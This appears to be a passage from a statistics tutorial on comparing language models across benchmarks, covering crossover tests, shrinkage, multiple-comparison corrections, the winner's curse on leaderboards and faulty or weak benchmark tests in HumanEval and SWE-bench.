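Since 2.18 is below 2.71, the MATH and HumanEval results do not establish a crossover. With two datasets, the test requires each model's lead to pass a one-sided 5% test, because 2.71 is the square of that test's threshold of 1.645 standard errors. This threshold is lower than the usual 1.96 because a reversal can only go one way once the large dataset has shown which model leads there. A lead of 1.8 standard errors on the small dataset could therefore support a crossover even though it would not be significant in a two-sided test.

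The critical values come from the situation without a crossover that most easily looks like one: a model is far ahead on one dataset and exactly level on all the others. If there are k datasets in total, each of the k − 1 level ones has a 50% chance of showing a lead for the other model. When h of them do, the sum of their squares follows a standard distribution, the chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. The p-value averages over the possible values of h, as SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* sets out:

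p = Σ (from h = 1 to k − 1) of [C(k − 1, h) / 2ᵏ⁻¹] × P(χ²ₕ > Q)

For MATH and HumanEval, p is half of 0.14, or 0.07.

Adding MGSM changes the result. The square for MGSM is 2.52, which brings the sum for Dreadnought's side to 4.70, above the threshold of 4.23. The p-value is 0.5 × 0.030 + 0.25 × 0.095 = 0.039. Neither lead is strong enough evidence alone, but together they support a real reversal, because two leads of that size would be unlikely if Dreadnought were not better on either dataset.

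This result shows that Dreadnought is probably better on HumanEval or MGSM, but not which one, so a buyer interested only in code has learned less than the p-value suggests. The result also depends on the choice of test. The range test, a common alternative, uses only the largest lead on each side. With three datasets, both leads must exceed 1.95 standard errors for the reversal to be significant. Dreadnought's largest lead is 1.59, on MGSM, and the range test's p-value is 0.11. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) reports that the range test's inventors expected it to be more powerful when only a few groups reverse, and the Gail–Simon test when several do. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

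Both tests assume that the gaps are roughly normally distributed, an assumption that fails for very small counts. With two datasets, the evaluator can instead run an exact one-sided McNemar test on each and take the larger p-value. For that p-value to fall below 0.05, the smaller dataset needs at least five discordant problems, all in the same model's favour. CodeBERT's lead of two functions on VLC gives a p-value of 0.25 at best.

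Crossover tests miss many real crossovers. Suppose Dreadnought is truly three points better on HumanEval and Galleon's lead on MATH is beyond doubt. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the Gail–Simon test would detect the crossover only 41% of the time. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated medical trials. In one pattern, where the reversed effects were small, the usual tests found the overall effect 94% of the time and the interaction 77% of the time, but the Gail–Simon test found the crossover only 4% of the time. A test that finds no crossover is therefore poor evidence that one model is better everywhere.

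*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) applies the two-sided requirement to language models that grade other models' answers. It compares 15 pairs of models across eight languages and reports that seven pairs reverse, each passing a one-sided test in both directions. But it tests each pair on the two languages with the most extreme opposite results, and it corrects for multiple tests only across the 15 pairs, not across the eight languages. With eight languages, the range test would require 2.44 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645, so some of the seven reversals may be weaker than they look.

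Whether the reversal between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a real difference depends on how precise the scores are. Opus leads by 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and trails by 4.8 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If each model had attempted every problem once, Wang's rule would put the standard errors at about 5.9 and 5.6 points, assuming the science set has 70 problems. The interaction would then have a p-value of 0.16, and the crossover test would clearly fail, with a Q of 0.7. If averaging several attempts had halved both standard errors, the same scores would give an interaction p-value of 0.005 and a Q of 3.0, which would pass the crossover test. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

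### Estimating the true gap by shrinkage

A buyer has to choose a model even when no test gives a clear result, so an estimate of the true gap is often more useful than a test. The HumanEval result helps estimate that gap, and so does the MATH result if a model's advantage on one dataset tends to carry over to others.

Call the typical distance between the true gaps on two datasets the spread, s. Before seeing any HumanEval results, the best guess for the gap there is MATH's 2.5 points. The variance of that guess is V = 0.7² + s², because the MATH score is slightly uncertain and the gap may change between datasets. The estimate is then a weighted average:

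weight on HumanEval's own result = V / (V + 2.1²)

With a spread of 1.5 points, V is 2.74 and the weight is 38%. The estimated gap is 0.38 × (−3.1) + 0.62 × 2.5, or about +0.4, with a standard error of 1.3. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls a noisy result towards the estimate from the other data. Dreadnought has a 39% chance of being truly better on HumanEval, despite its 3.1-point lead. With a spread of 5 points, the weight rises to 85% and the chance to 88%.

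| Spread between datasets | Estimated gap on HumanEval | Chance that Dreadnought is better there | The same chance with MGSM included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +1.9 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 | +1.1 | 15% | 37% |
| 1.5 | +0.4 | 39% | 62% |
| 2 | −0.3 | 59% | 76% |
| 3 | −1.3 | 78% | 86% |
| 5 | −2.3 | 88% | 91% |
| 10 | −2.9 | 92% | 92% |

The last column assumes that the three true gaps vary around a common average and that any two typically differ by s. The MGSM result matters most when s is small, because the true gaps on the other datasets are then close to the one on MGSM. The chance never exceeds 93%, the value from the HumanEval result alone, however large s is.

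Even a likely crossover can be too small to matter. At a spread of 5 points, Dreadnought has an 88% chance of being better on HumanEval using MATH alone, but only a 74% chance of being better by at least one point. Bayman and colleagues give the example of a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. With cooling, the share of patients with a good outcome rose from 57% to 69% among men and fell from 66% to 64% among women. The interaction between cooling and sex had a p-value of 0.03. In their Bayesian model, the probability of a crossover rose from 16% before the data to 64% after. But the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other by a clinically important amount, which they set at about ten points each way, was effectively zero.

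The main objection to shrinkage is that it treats the datasets as interchangeable. MATH and HumanEval test different skills, and someone who already expects Dreadnought to be a coding specialist has no reason to start from its mathematics score. Bayman and colleagues cite earlier work recommending that a group be left out of the pooling if it was of special interest in advance. Someone without that expectation who ignores MATH is assuming an unlimited spread, which is also a strong assumption.

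### A study that found no interaction

The three gaps in Miller's table provide little information about the spread. A standard estimate from them is about 5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 28 points. Better evidence has to come from many models tested on the same datasets.

Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, tested 20 open models with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters and compared their pass@1 on three sets of Python problems, HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury. They found no significant interaction between model size and benchmark, and concluded that performance remains relatively stable across coding tasks. They suggest that practitioners could therefore use one good model for a variety of programming tasks.

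Hasan and colleagues put the models into three groups by number of parameters and tested whether the gaps between the groups' averages changed from one benchmark to another. They used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation due to a factor by the unexplained variation. The ratio, F, is about 1 on average when the factor has no effect. For the interaction between size group and benchmark, F was 0.12 and the p-value was 0.97. Because the test compared group averages, two models in the same group could swap places without affecting the result.

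The test was also very insensitive because scores varied so much among models of similar size. HumanEval scores in the smallest group ranged from 3% to 59%, and the unexplained standard deviation was 21.5 points. The true gap between the largest and smallest models would have had to change by about 44 points from one benchmark to another for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

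Much of that insensitivity was avoidable. The analysis treated the 60 scores as independent, although each model contributed three of them. A weak model tends to be weak on all three benchmarks, and comparing each model with itself removes these overall differences between models. Repeating the analysis this way with the published scores gives an F of 0.78 for the interaction (p = 0.55), so there is still no sign that larger and smaller models respond differently to the benchmarks. The detectable change falls from 44 points to about 17. The p-value for the effect of the benchmark itself falls from 0.21 to 0.0003, and that effect comes mainly from the models' higher scores on Mercury.

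Some pairs of models do change order between benchmarks in these data. Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, beat DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B by 52% to 32% on HumanEval but lost by 22% to 44% on MBPP. Both leads are more than 3.7 standard errors, even using unpaired standard errors for single attempts and treating MBPP as no larger than HumanEval. Q is about 14, far above the threshold of 2.71. This is the most striking reversal among 190 possible pairs, so selection partly explains its size, but chance is still an implausible explanation.

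### Where to learn the spread

The same published scores show that the spread depends heavily on which models an evaluator compares. Eight model families in the study include at least two sizes. Here is how far the largest version led the smallest on the two benchmarks:

| Family | Lead on HumanEval | Lead on MBPP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 14 | 15 | 1 |
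| StarCoder2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| PolyCoder | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Yi-Coder | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| CodeGemma | 35 | 15 | 20 |

In six of the eight families, the lead changed by two points or less. For two models picked at random from all 20, the typical change (the standard deviation) was about 16 points. Phi-1, CodeGemma 2B and the two OpenCodeInterpreter models account for much of that. Among the other 16 models, the typical change was about 7 points, and chance probably explains a little of it.

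If Galleon and Dreadnought were two versions of one model, it would be reasonable to assume a spread of one or two points, and the HumanEval reversal would have about an even chance of being real, or less. For models from different companies, five points or more seems a better assumption. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python problems, and the gap between two models could easily change more between mathematics and code than between these two datasets. With a spread of five points or more, Dreadnought is probably the better model on HumanEval, even though no statistical test on that dataset alone establishes it.

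These figures come from small models released between 2022 and 2024, so they are only a rough guide to current models. The shrinkage formula assumes that changes in the gap follow a normal distribution. In these figures, most models changed little and a few changed a lot, so the formula shrinks a true specialist's result too much.

Some recent work estimates the spread directly. *DEPART* (2026) fits a hierarchical model, which estimates many related effects together, to scores for combinations of model, benchmark and language. It expresses the interaction between models and languages as a single standard deviation, in points of accuracy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint model to nine agent benchmarks and separates ability that carries over between benchmarks from ability specific to one benchmark. Adding tasks to a benchmark makes its result more precise, but only adding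 benchmarks reduces the uncertainty about how a model will do on a new one. The method depends on benchmarks having models or scaffolds in common. Where they don't, the estimates rest on the statistical model's assumptions.

The spread also determines how common true reversals should be. If the true gaps on different datasets are normally distributed around an average, the weaker model is truly better on a share of datasets equal to

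Φ(−average gap / standard deviation of the gaps)

Boos and colleagues calculate this share as 2% when the standard deviation is half the average gap, 16% when the two are equal, and 31% when the standard deviation is twice the gap. With more datasets, at least one true reversal becomes likely. Even at 2% per dataset, there is about a 21% chance of at least one true reversal among ten datasets.

Medical statisticians are generally sceptical of reversals. In *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients*, Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues advise readers to disbelieve most apparent reversals, because later trials have usually failed to reproduce them consistently. This advice works well for two versions of one model, where the newer one is usually better at everything or nearly everything. It fits less well when two leading models from different companies are almost level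 on average. The average gap between them is then small compared with how much the gap varies from dataset to dataset, so real reversals should be common, although it may still be hard to tell which datasets have them.

### What a mechanism adds

A reversal is easier to believe if there was already a reason to expect it. Suppose Dreadnought's makers had announced before any testing that they had trained it on much more code, and an evaluator had therefore predicted a lead of about three points on code. The HumanEval result is about 26 times as probable if that prediction is right as it would be if the true gap were the same as on MATH. If those are the only two possibilities, someone who gave the prediction a 30% chance beforehand should now give it 92%. An initial 5% should rise to 58%, and an initial 1% to 21%.

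The calculation is valid only if the evaluator fixed the prediction before seeing the result. An evaluator who sees a gap of −3.1 and then proposes a mechanism worth three points has chosen the explanation to fit the result, so the factor of 26 overstates the evidence. Such explanations are easy to produce. Hasan and colleagues plausibly attribute Phi-1's uneven scores to its training data and specialisation, but a different explanation would have been just as easy to find if Phi-1 had done well on MBPP and badly on HumanEval.

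An explanation that comes after the result can still be useful if it leads to a new prediction. If GraphCodeBERT beats CodeBERT on some projects because it takes a program's data flow as input, its advantage should be larger in functions where a flaw depends on a value passing through several variables. An evaluator could label those functions without looking at either model's answers, then compare the gap between the models on those functions with the gap on the rest. If GraphCodeBERT's advantage were no larger on the labeled functions, the explanation would lose most of its support, even if the overall lead were real.

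### Fresh problems of the same kind

The most direct check is to test both models on new problems of the kind that produced the reversal, which requires no assumption about the spread or theory about the models. Rerunning the same 164 problems is a weaker check because it reduces only the noise between runs.

The evaluator should first decide what would confirm the reversal, such as a lead for Dreadnought that passes a one-sided 5% test on the new problems alone. The original result prompted the check, so including it would bias the test towards a reversal. If Dreadnought's true lead is 3.1 points and the noise per problem stays the same, about 470 new problems would give an 80% chance of confirming it. A true lead of two points would require about 1,100.

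Writing that many new problems is a lot of work, but sometimes they already exist. On VeriContest, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by two problems on the smaller set, and the 706 problems outside that set were enough to reverse the lead. An evaluator who plans to publish a small subset can hold back the rest to check the subset's results.

The new problems have to match the original ones closely, because a different dataset measures something different. Phi-1 leads DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval but trails it by 22 points on MBPP, which rules out a general advantage at short Python problems. The MBPP result doesn't show whether Phi-1 is good at problems written in HumanEval's style or only at HumanEval's 164 problems. Testing both models on new problems written to HumanEval's specification would show which.

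## Many comparisons and selected results

Phi-1's reversal against DeepSeek-Coder stood out among 190 possible pairs of models. How much evidence such a reversal provides depends partly on how many other results a reader could have noticed instead.

### How many reversals to expect

Suppose model A is truly three points better than model B on each of eight benchmarks of HumanEval's size, and the standard error of each difference is four points. By the normal formula for flips, B has a 22.7% chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. If the errors are independent, A leads on all eight with probability (1 − 0.227)⁸, or 13%, so at least one reversal appears about 87% of the time even though A is better on every benchmark.

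The average number of reversals is 8 × 0.227, or 1.8. The probability of exactly one reversal is 30%, of exactly two 31%, and of three or more 26%. A reader who looks only at B's best benchmark will see B ahead by 2.7 points on average.

If someone had named that benchmark before the evaluation, a one-sided 5% test would require B to lead by 1.645 standard errors, or 6.6 points. Choosing it afterwards gives B eight chances at such a lead. If the two models are equal, at least one of the eight benchmarks will give a one-sided p-value of 0.03 or less in B's favour 22% of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% across all eight benchmarks, the test on the chosen one has to use a threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.00625, which requires a lead of 2.5 standard errors, or 10 points.

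### Correcting a family of tests

A family is the set of tests that could have produced a given claim. If the claim is "B is better on at least one of these benchmarks", the family has eight tests, including any that the evaluator ran but left out of the paper. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of 100 independent tests at the 5% level with no true differences. On average, five are significant, and the probability of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

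The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Holm procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer true differences:

1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Every p-value before it is significant, and the rest are not.

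The thresholds loosen because each test that passes its threshold leaves fewer tests that could still give a false positive. Holm's method works however the tests depend on each other.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a weaker aim. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

1. Sort the p-values in the same way.
2. Compare the p-value at position i with 0.05 × i/N.
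3. Find the last one that is at or below its threshold. That p-value and all smaller ones are significant, even if some of the smaller ones missed their own thresholds.

Here are both procedures on invented two-sided p-values for eight benchmarks:

| Position | Leader | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | A | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
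| 3 | A | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | A | 0.015 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | B | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | A | 0.045 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | B | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | A | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six results are significant without correction. Three remain significant under Holm, and five under Benjamini–Hochberg, including B's lead at position 5. Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. B's lead has an adjusted p-value of 0.12 under Holm and 0.048 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

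Holm is safer when the claim is about one reversal. Suppose A's four clear leads are real and the models are equal on the other four benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg would then falsely report a difference on at least one of those four about 12% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for a list of results to check on new problems, but it is too high for announcing that B is better at one kind of work.

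### Corrected and uncorrected studies

Tan, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Think Before You Code*, corrected for an unusually large number of comparisons. They modified the HumanEval and MBPP problems by adding an instruction to rename a parameter to an offensive word. They then tested a prompt that makes the model check for harmful content before it writes code. Comparing this prompt with four alternatives, on six metrics, for six models and two benchmarks, gives 288 tests. If there were no true differences, about 14 would be significant at the 5% level without correction. The Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.00017, and 258 of the tests remained significant under it. The other 30 either measured pass@1 or compared the prompt with a version that lacked its worked example.

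The count of 258 overstates the evidence because one of the six metrics is another divided by four, which makes 48 of the tests duplicates. The researchers also ran the tests on individual items, with five items per problem, one for each offensive word. If results on those five items tend to agree, the p-values are too small, and the Holm correction doesn't fix this.

In other studies, including the one by Xie and colleagues, readers have to allow for the number of comparisons themselves. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how far someone can reword a task before a model's program changes. They compared four models in pairs under ten measures of the distance between texts, for a total of 60 tests, and judged significance at the ordinary 5% level. Four of the six pairs differed significantly under one measure, RoBERTa, and none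 did under two others, so they concluded that RoBERTa was the most powerful. It may be, but when ten measures are tried, the one with the most significant results will look powerful even if it came out ahead by chance.

The choice of which comparisons to correct together can also decide whether a result is significant. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) asked seven models to write Python classes of three kinds: synthetic ones, real ones from older projects that the models had probably seen in training, and real ones from newer projects. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 21 comparisons together. The 14 comparisons of synthetic with real classes showed gaps of 44 to 61 points and were easily significant. Of the seven comparisons between older and newer projects, only the one for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was significant, with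 an adjusted p-value of 0.019.

That result ranked 15th of the 21 p-values, so its unadjusted p-value must have been about 0.019 × 15/21, or 0.014. If the seven comparisons of older with newer code had been treated as a separate family, the Holm correction would have multiplied this by seven, giving 0.095. Grouping them with the 14 obvious differences made it easier for a doubtful one to reach significance. A family of seven seems the better choice here, because whether models do better on code they have seen is a separate question from whether synthetic classes are easy. Rahman and colleagues call the effect negligible in any case.

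### Counting the winners in a table

The table in Tan and colleagues' paper bolds the best of four prompting strategies for each of six models on two benchmarks, so pass@1 has 12 winners. If the four strategies were equally good and the 12 comparisons independent, each strategy would win three on average. The strategy with the most wins would have about five by chance, and any given strategy would have a 97% chance of winning at least once.

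The new prompt won nine of the 12 comparisons. If all four strategies were equally good, one of them would win that many only about 0.2% of the time, so the new prompt's advantage in pass@1 is probably real for most of these models. The other three wins are less convincing. On the MBPP problems, for example, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 94.9% and 95.7% with all four strategies, and the plain prompt scored highest. This is a reversal in the table, but a lead of less than a percentage point over the next two strategies is no reason to prefer the plain prompt for that model.

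### Choosing the best of several scores

Selection can also happen before anyone publishes a table. A developer may train a model with several seeds, save several checkpoints or try several prompts, and report the highest score. If the k scores all have the same true value μ and a normal error with standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = μ + σ × E_k, where E_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ is the share of its area below x. The last column sets σ to 1.5 points, the median run-to-run figure that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents.

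| Scores to choose from (k) | E_k | Expected gain from choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |

Their ten runs of Qwen3-32B fit this well, as the best was 2.5 points above the average.

Seeds and reruns differ mostly by luck, but some prompts and checkpoints really are better than others. Suppose the true scores of five prompts have a standard deviation of one point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of two points. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will appear 2.6 points better than the mean but will truly be only about 0.5 points better. The rest of that lead should vanish on new problems, so the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set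 of problems and report its score on another.

Selection inflates scores most on small benchmarks, where it can produce a reversal by itself. Suppose B's true score is three points higher than A's on every benchmark, but A's developer reports the best of ten runs and B's developer reports a single run. In Miller's example, run noise on 164 problems is 3.2 points, so selection adds 4.9 points to A's score and puts A ahead by about two points. On 2,000 problems of the same kind, run noise is 0.9 points and selection adds only 1.4, so A trails by 1.6.

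### Leaderboards

The best-documented case of selective submission concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. The versions probably differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead may have been real. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site. They mainly recommend publishing every submitted score permanently, and also suggest limiting the number of private versions,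 for example to three at a time.

The top of a leaderboard is inflated even if every developer submits one honest score, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. This is the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size for SWE-bench Verified, using a snapshot with 173 entries:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 problems at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
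2. Take the winner's score on this draw and subtract its score on the full 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), because smaller samples are noisier.

The method draws fewer than 500 problems so that noise outweighs the small observed gaps between nearly equal models. Otherwise it would treat those gaps as real.

Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, a score that luck had inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. In the resamples, those two came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26.4% of the time. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The 0.9-point figure is only a rough guide to whether a rise was real, because luck had also inflated each previous record and the two errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

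Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a set of 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing the leader on half the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. With the correction, the average error in the leader's score fell from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction covers only the luck of which problems were on the benchmark, not any additional noise from rerunning the models or bias from selective submission.

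### Testing across datasets

An evaluator who wants to know which model is better in general can use each dataset as one observation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends comparing two models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, applied to datasets instead of problems. In Demšar's example, tuning one setting of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, improved its score on ten datasets, lowered it on two and made no difference on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for a difference to be significant, so the improvement is significant despite the two reversals.

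With eight datasets, significance is much harder to reach. If one model leads on seven, the result is significant only if its single loss is among the three smallest gaps. The test also doesn't account for how precise each gap is. For the F1 scores of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, it would give the highest rank to the VLC gap, even though that gap came from two functions.

For three or more models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, then follow-up tests to find which models differ. The Friedman test ranks the models within each dataset and compares their average ranks. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* describes more powerful follow-up procedures for comparing every pair of models.

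A significant rank test doesn't show how many datasets favour the better model. Dror and colleagues estimate that number with a method called replicability analysis. For independent datasets it works as follows:

1. Sort the N one-sided p-values for "A is better on this dataset".
2. To test whether A is better on at least u datasets, set aside the u − 1 smallest p-values.
3. Add up −2 ln p for the rest, and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom.
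4. Start at u = 1 and continue until a test fails at the 5% level. The last u that passed is the estimate.

If A were better on only u − 1 datasets, the p-values left after removing the u − 1 smallest should not be unusually small. The method overestimates the number of datasets on which A is better at most 5% of the time. For datasets that share data, a stricter version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1 instead.

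One of their examples compares two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate leads on all seven, with p-values of 0.005, 0.038, 0.082, 0.091, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. Only two are below 0.05, and only one remains significant after Holm's correction. But for u = 5, the three largest p-values give a total of 12.9, just above the critical value of 12.6. Mate is therefore better on at least five of the seven, although the data don't show which ones.

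The method needs care when each program wins some of the comparisons. Dror and colleagues also compared MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 23 languages. They report that MIMICK is better in at least 16 languages, and they use Holm's procedure to identify six of them. But their p-values are two-sided, so a clear loss counts the same as a clear win. By the published accuracies, MIMICK leads in three of the six (Hungarian, Chinese and Czech) and trails in the other three (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). Repeating the calculation with one-sided p-values shows that each program is better in at least four languages, so the data don't support a broad win for MIMICK.

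### Whether correction costs too much power

Small benchmarks have little power, and correcting for multiple comparisons reduces it further. In the example with eight benchmarks, a single two-sided test has 12% power to detect A's three-point lead. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, power falls to about 2%, so an evaluator who corrects every comparison will rarely detect a lead of this size.

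The objection is correct about that example, but the low power there came mostly from the small samples. If a test has 80% power, correcting for eight comparisons lowers it to 53%, and about 63% more problems would bring it back to 80%. The number of problems needed grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Even 288 comparisons require only 2.7 times as many problems as the uncorrected test.

Large differences are still significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Tan and colleagues' data, the new prompt raised CodeGemma's pass@1 from 33% to 60% on MBPP but cut it from 28% to 4% on HumanEval, where the model mostly answered in prose without code. Even if the five versions of each problem count as one observation, the HumanEval drop is more than five standard errors, far beyond what the Holm correction requires for 288 tests.

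Evaluators can also run fewer tests. If A leads by three points on each of eight benchmarks, a single test of the average lead has 56% power, compared with 12% for each separate test. The single test can't show whether B is better on a particular benchmark. To check that, evaluators can use the uncorrected table to choose the most promising reversal, then test it once on new problems. This result needs no correction because they test only one claim on the new data.

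## Reversals caused by tests, labels and setup

A reversal can pass every statistical test and reappear on every rerun even though neither model is better at coding. This happens when the lead comes from systematic error, which is measurement error that does not average out over repeated runs. For example, an incorrect test in the benchmark rejects the same correct program every time it runs.

Suppose models A and B are equally good at the 164 problems of a benchmark like HumanEval, and each can solve about half of them. On five problems, the tests call a helper function by a name that the description never mentions. A tends to choose that name and B tends to choose another, so A passes all five and B fails all five, although both write working code. A therefore leads by 5/164, or 3.0 points. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points with one run each. If nearly all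 of that is run noise, averaging K runs divides it by √K:

| Runs of each model | Standard error | A's false lead, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.6 points | 5.5 | 0.00000003 |

Most people would ignore the lead after one run, but it looks certain after 50. The measured gap typically misses the true one by √(b² + SE²), where b is the systematic error in the gap and SE is its standard error. That is 5.0 points with one run and 3.1 with 50. More runs reduce only SE, so the typical miss can never fall below 3.0 points.

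Adding problems doesn't help if the same people write them in the same way. If 3% of 2,000 problems had the same fault, A would still lead by three points, which is now 2.7 standard errors. If B were truly two points better, A would still lead by one, and new problems from the same people would tend to give the same wrong order.

Only faults that affect the two models unequally can reverse their ranking. If the tests rejected five correct programs from each model, both scores would be three points too low, but the gap between them would be right. A benchmark's error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether its rankings are wrong.

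### Tests that accept wrong programs

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that passed every test even though its last step converted the sorted list to a set, which doesn't keep the order.

To catch such errors, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing problems. ChatGPT generates about 30 inputs for each problem, and EvalPlus makes about 1,000 more by altering them, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. A model's program has to give the same output as the reference solution on all of them. The additions raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by the researchers' count, to 764. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. A missing bracket made one of these solutions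 reject 31 December 1999 as an invalid date.

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, changed the order of three leading models of the time:

| Model | Solved, original tests | Solved, HumanEval+ | Sampled pass@1, original tests | Sampled pass@1, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 120 of 164 | 104 of 164 | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 of 164 | 106 of 164 | 61.6% | 54.5% |
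| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 of 164 | 110 of 164 | 71.6% | 67.0% |

The first two columns of results use one answer per problem, generated at temperature zero. Phind went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead, and WizardCoder went from level with ChatGPT to two ahead. Liu and colleagues conclude that both open models are better than ChatGPT.

Their sampled results support only part of this. Averaged over many random answers, WizardCoder trailed ChatGPT by about eight points under both sets of tests, while Phind led ChatGPT by 2.2 points under the original tests and by 4.5 with the added ones. (The comparison slightly favours the open models, because their figures use the best of four temperatures and ChatGPT's use only one.) So the original tests did overstate ChatGPT's performance relative to Phind's, but by about two points, not the 5.5 points seen with single answers.

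SWE-bench has the same weakness. One of its issues requires a plotting library to handle missing values in either of two inputs, but the original test covered only the case where both had missing values. An IBM agent's patch (a proposed change to the code) passed that test but crashed when only one input had missing values. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write more tests, ran them on each accepted patch and on the developers' own fix, and manually reviewed the cases where the two behaved differently. They also corrected the script that reads test results from the log, because it sometimes misread other text as a test name.

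They found that the benchmark had accepted 345 wrong patches, 176 on SWE-bench Lite (a 300-problem subset) and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The errors were spread unevenly across agents. On Lite, an agent called Gru lost eight of its 107 passes, while SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept all 69. The corrections changed 18 of 44 places on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one.

The corrected tests mostly reordered agents whose scores were already too close to tell apart. On Verified, Amazon Q Developer Agent had solved 275 problems and devlo 271. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, so they tied at 268. On Lite, SWE-agent had solved 55 problems with GPT-4o and 54 with GPT-4, but the corrected scores were 51 and 52. By the published percentages, the corrected tests reversed no lead of more than four problems on Lite, and a lead of four can never be significant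 in the exact McNemar test.

Yu and colleagues tested only patches that the benchmark had accepted, so they could only change passes to failures. Their results don't show how often the benchmark's tests reject a correct patch.

### Faulty problems and leaked solutions

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they judged 82 (59.4%) to be seriously faulty. In 49 of these, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix, and in 26 they check for behaviour not specified in the problem description. The other seven have assorted faults. One problem is based on a change to a mathematics library that fixed three separate issues. Its description covers only the third issue but its tests check all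 three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model found hard, which are probably faulty more often than the rest. The audit still implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

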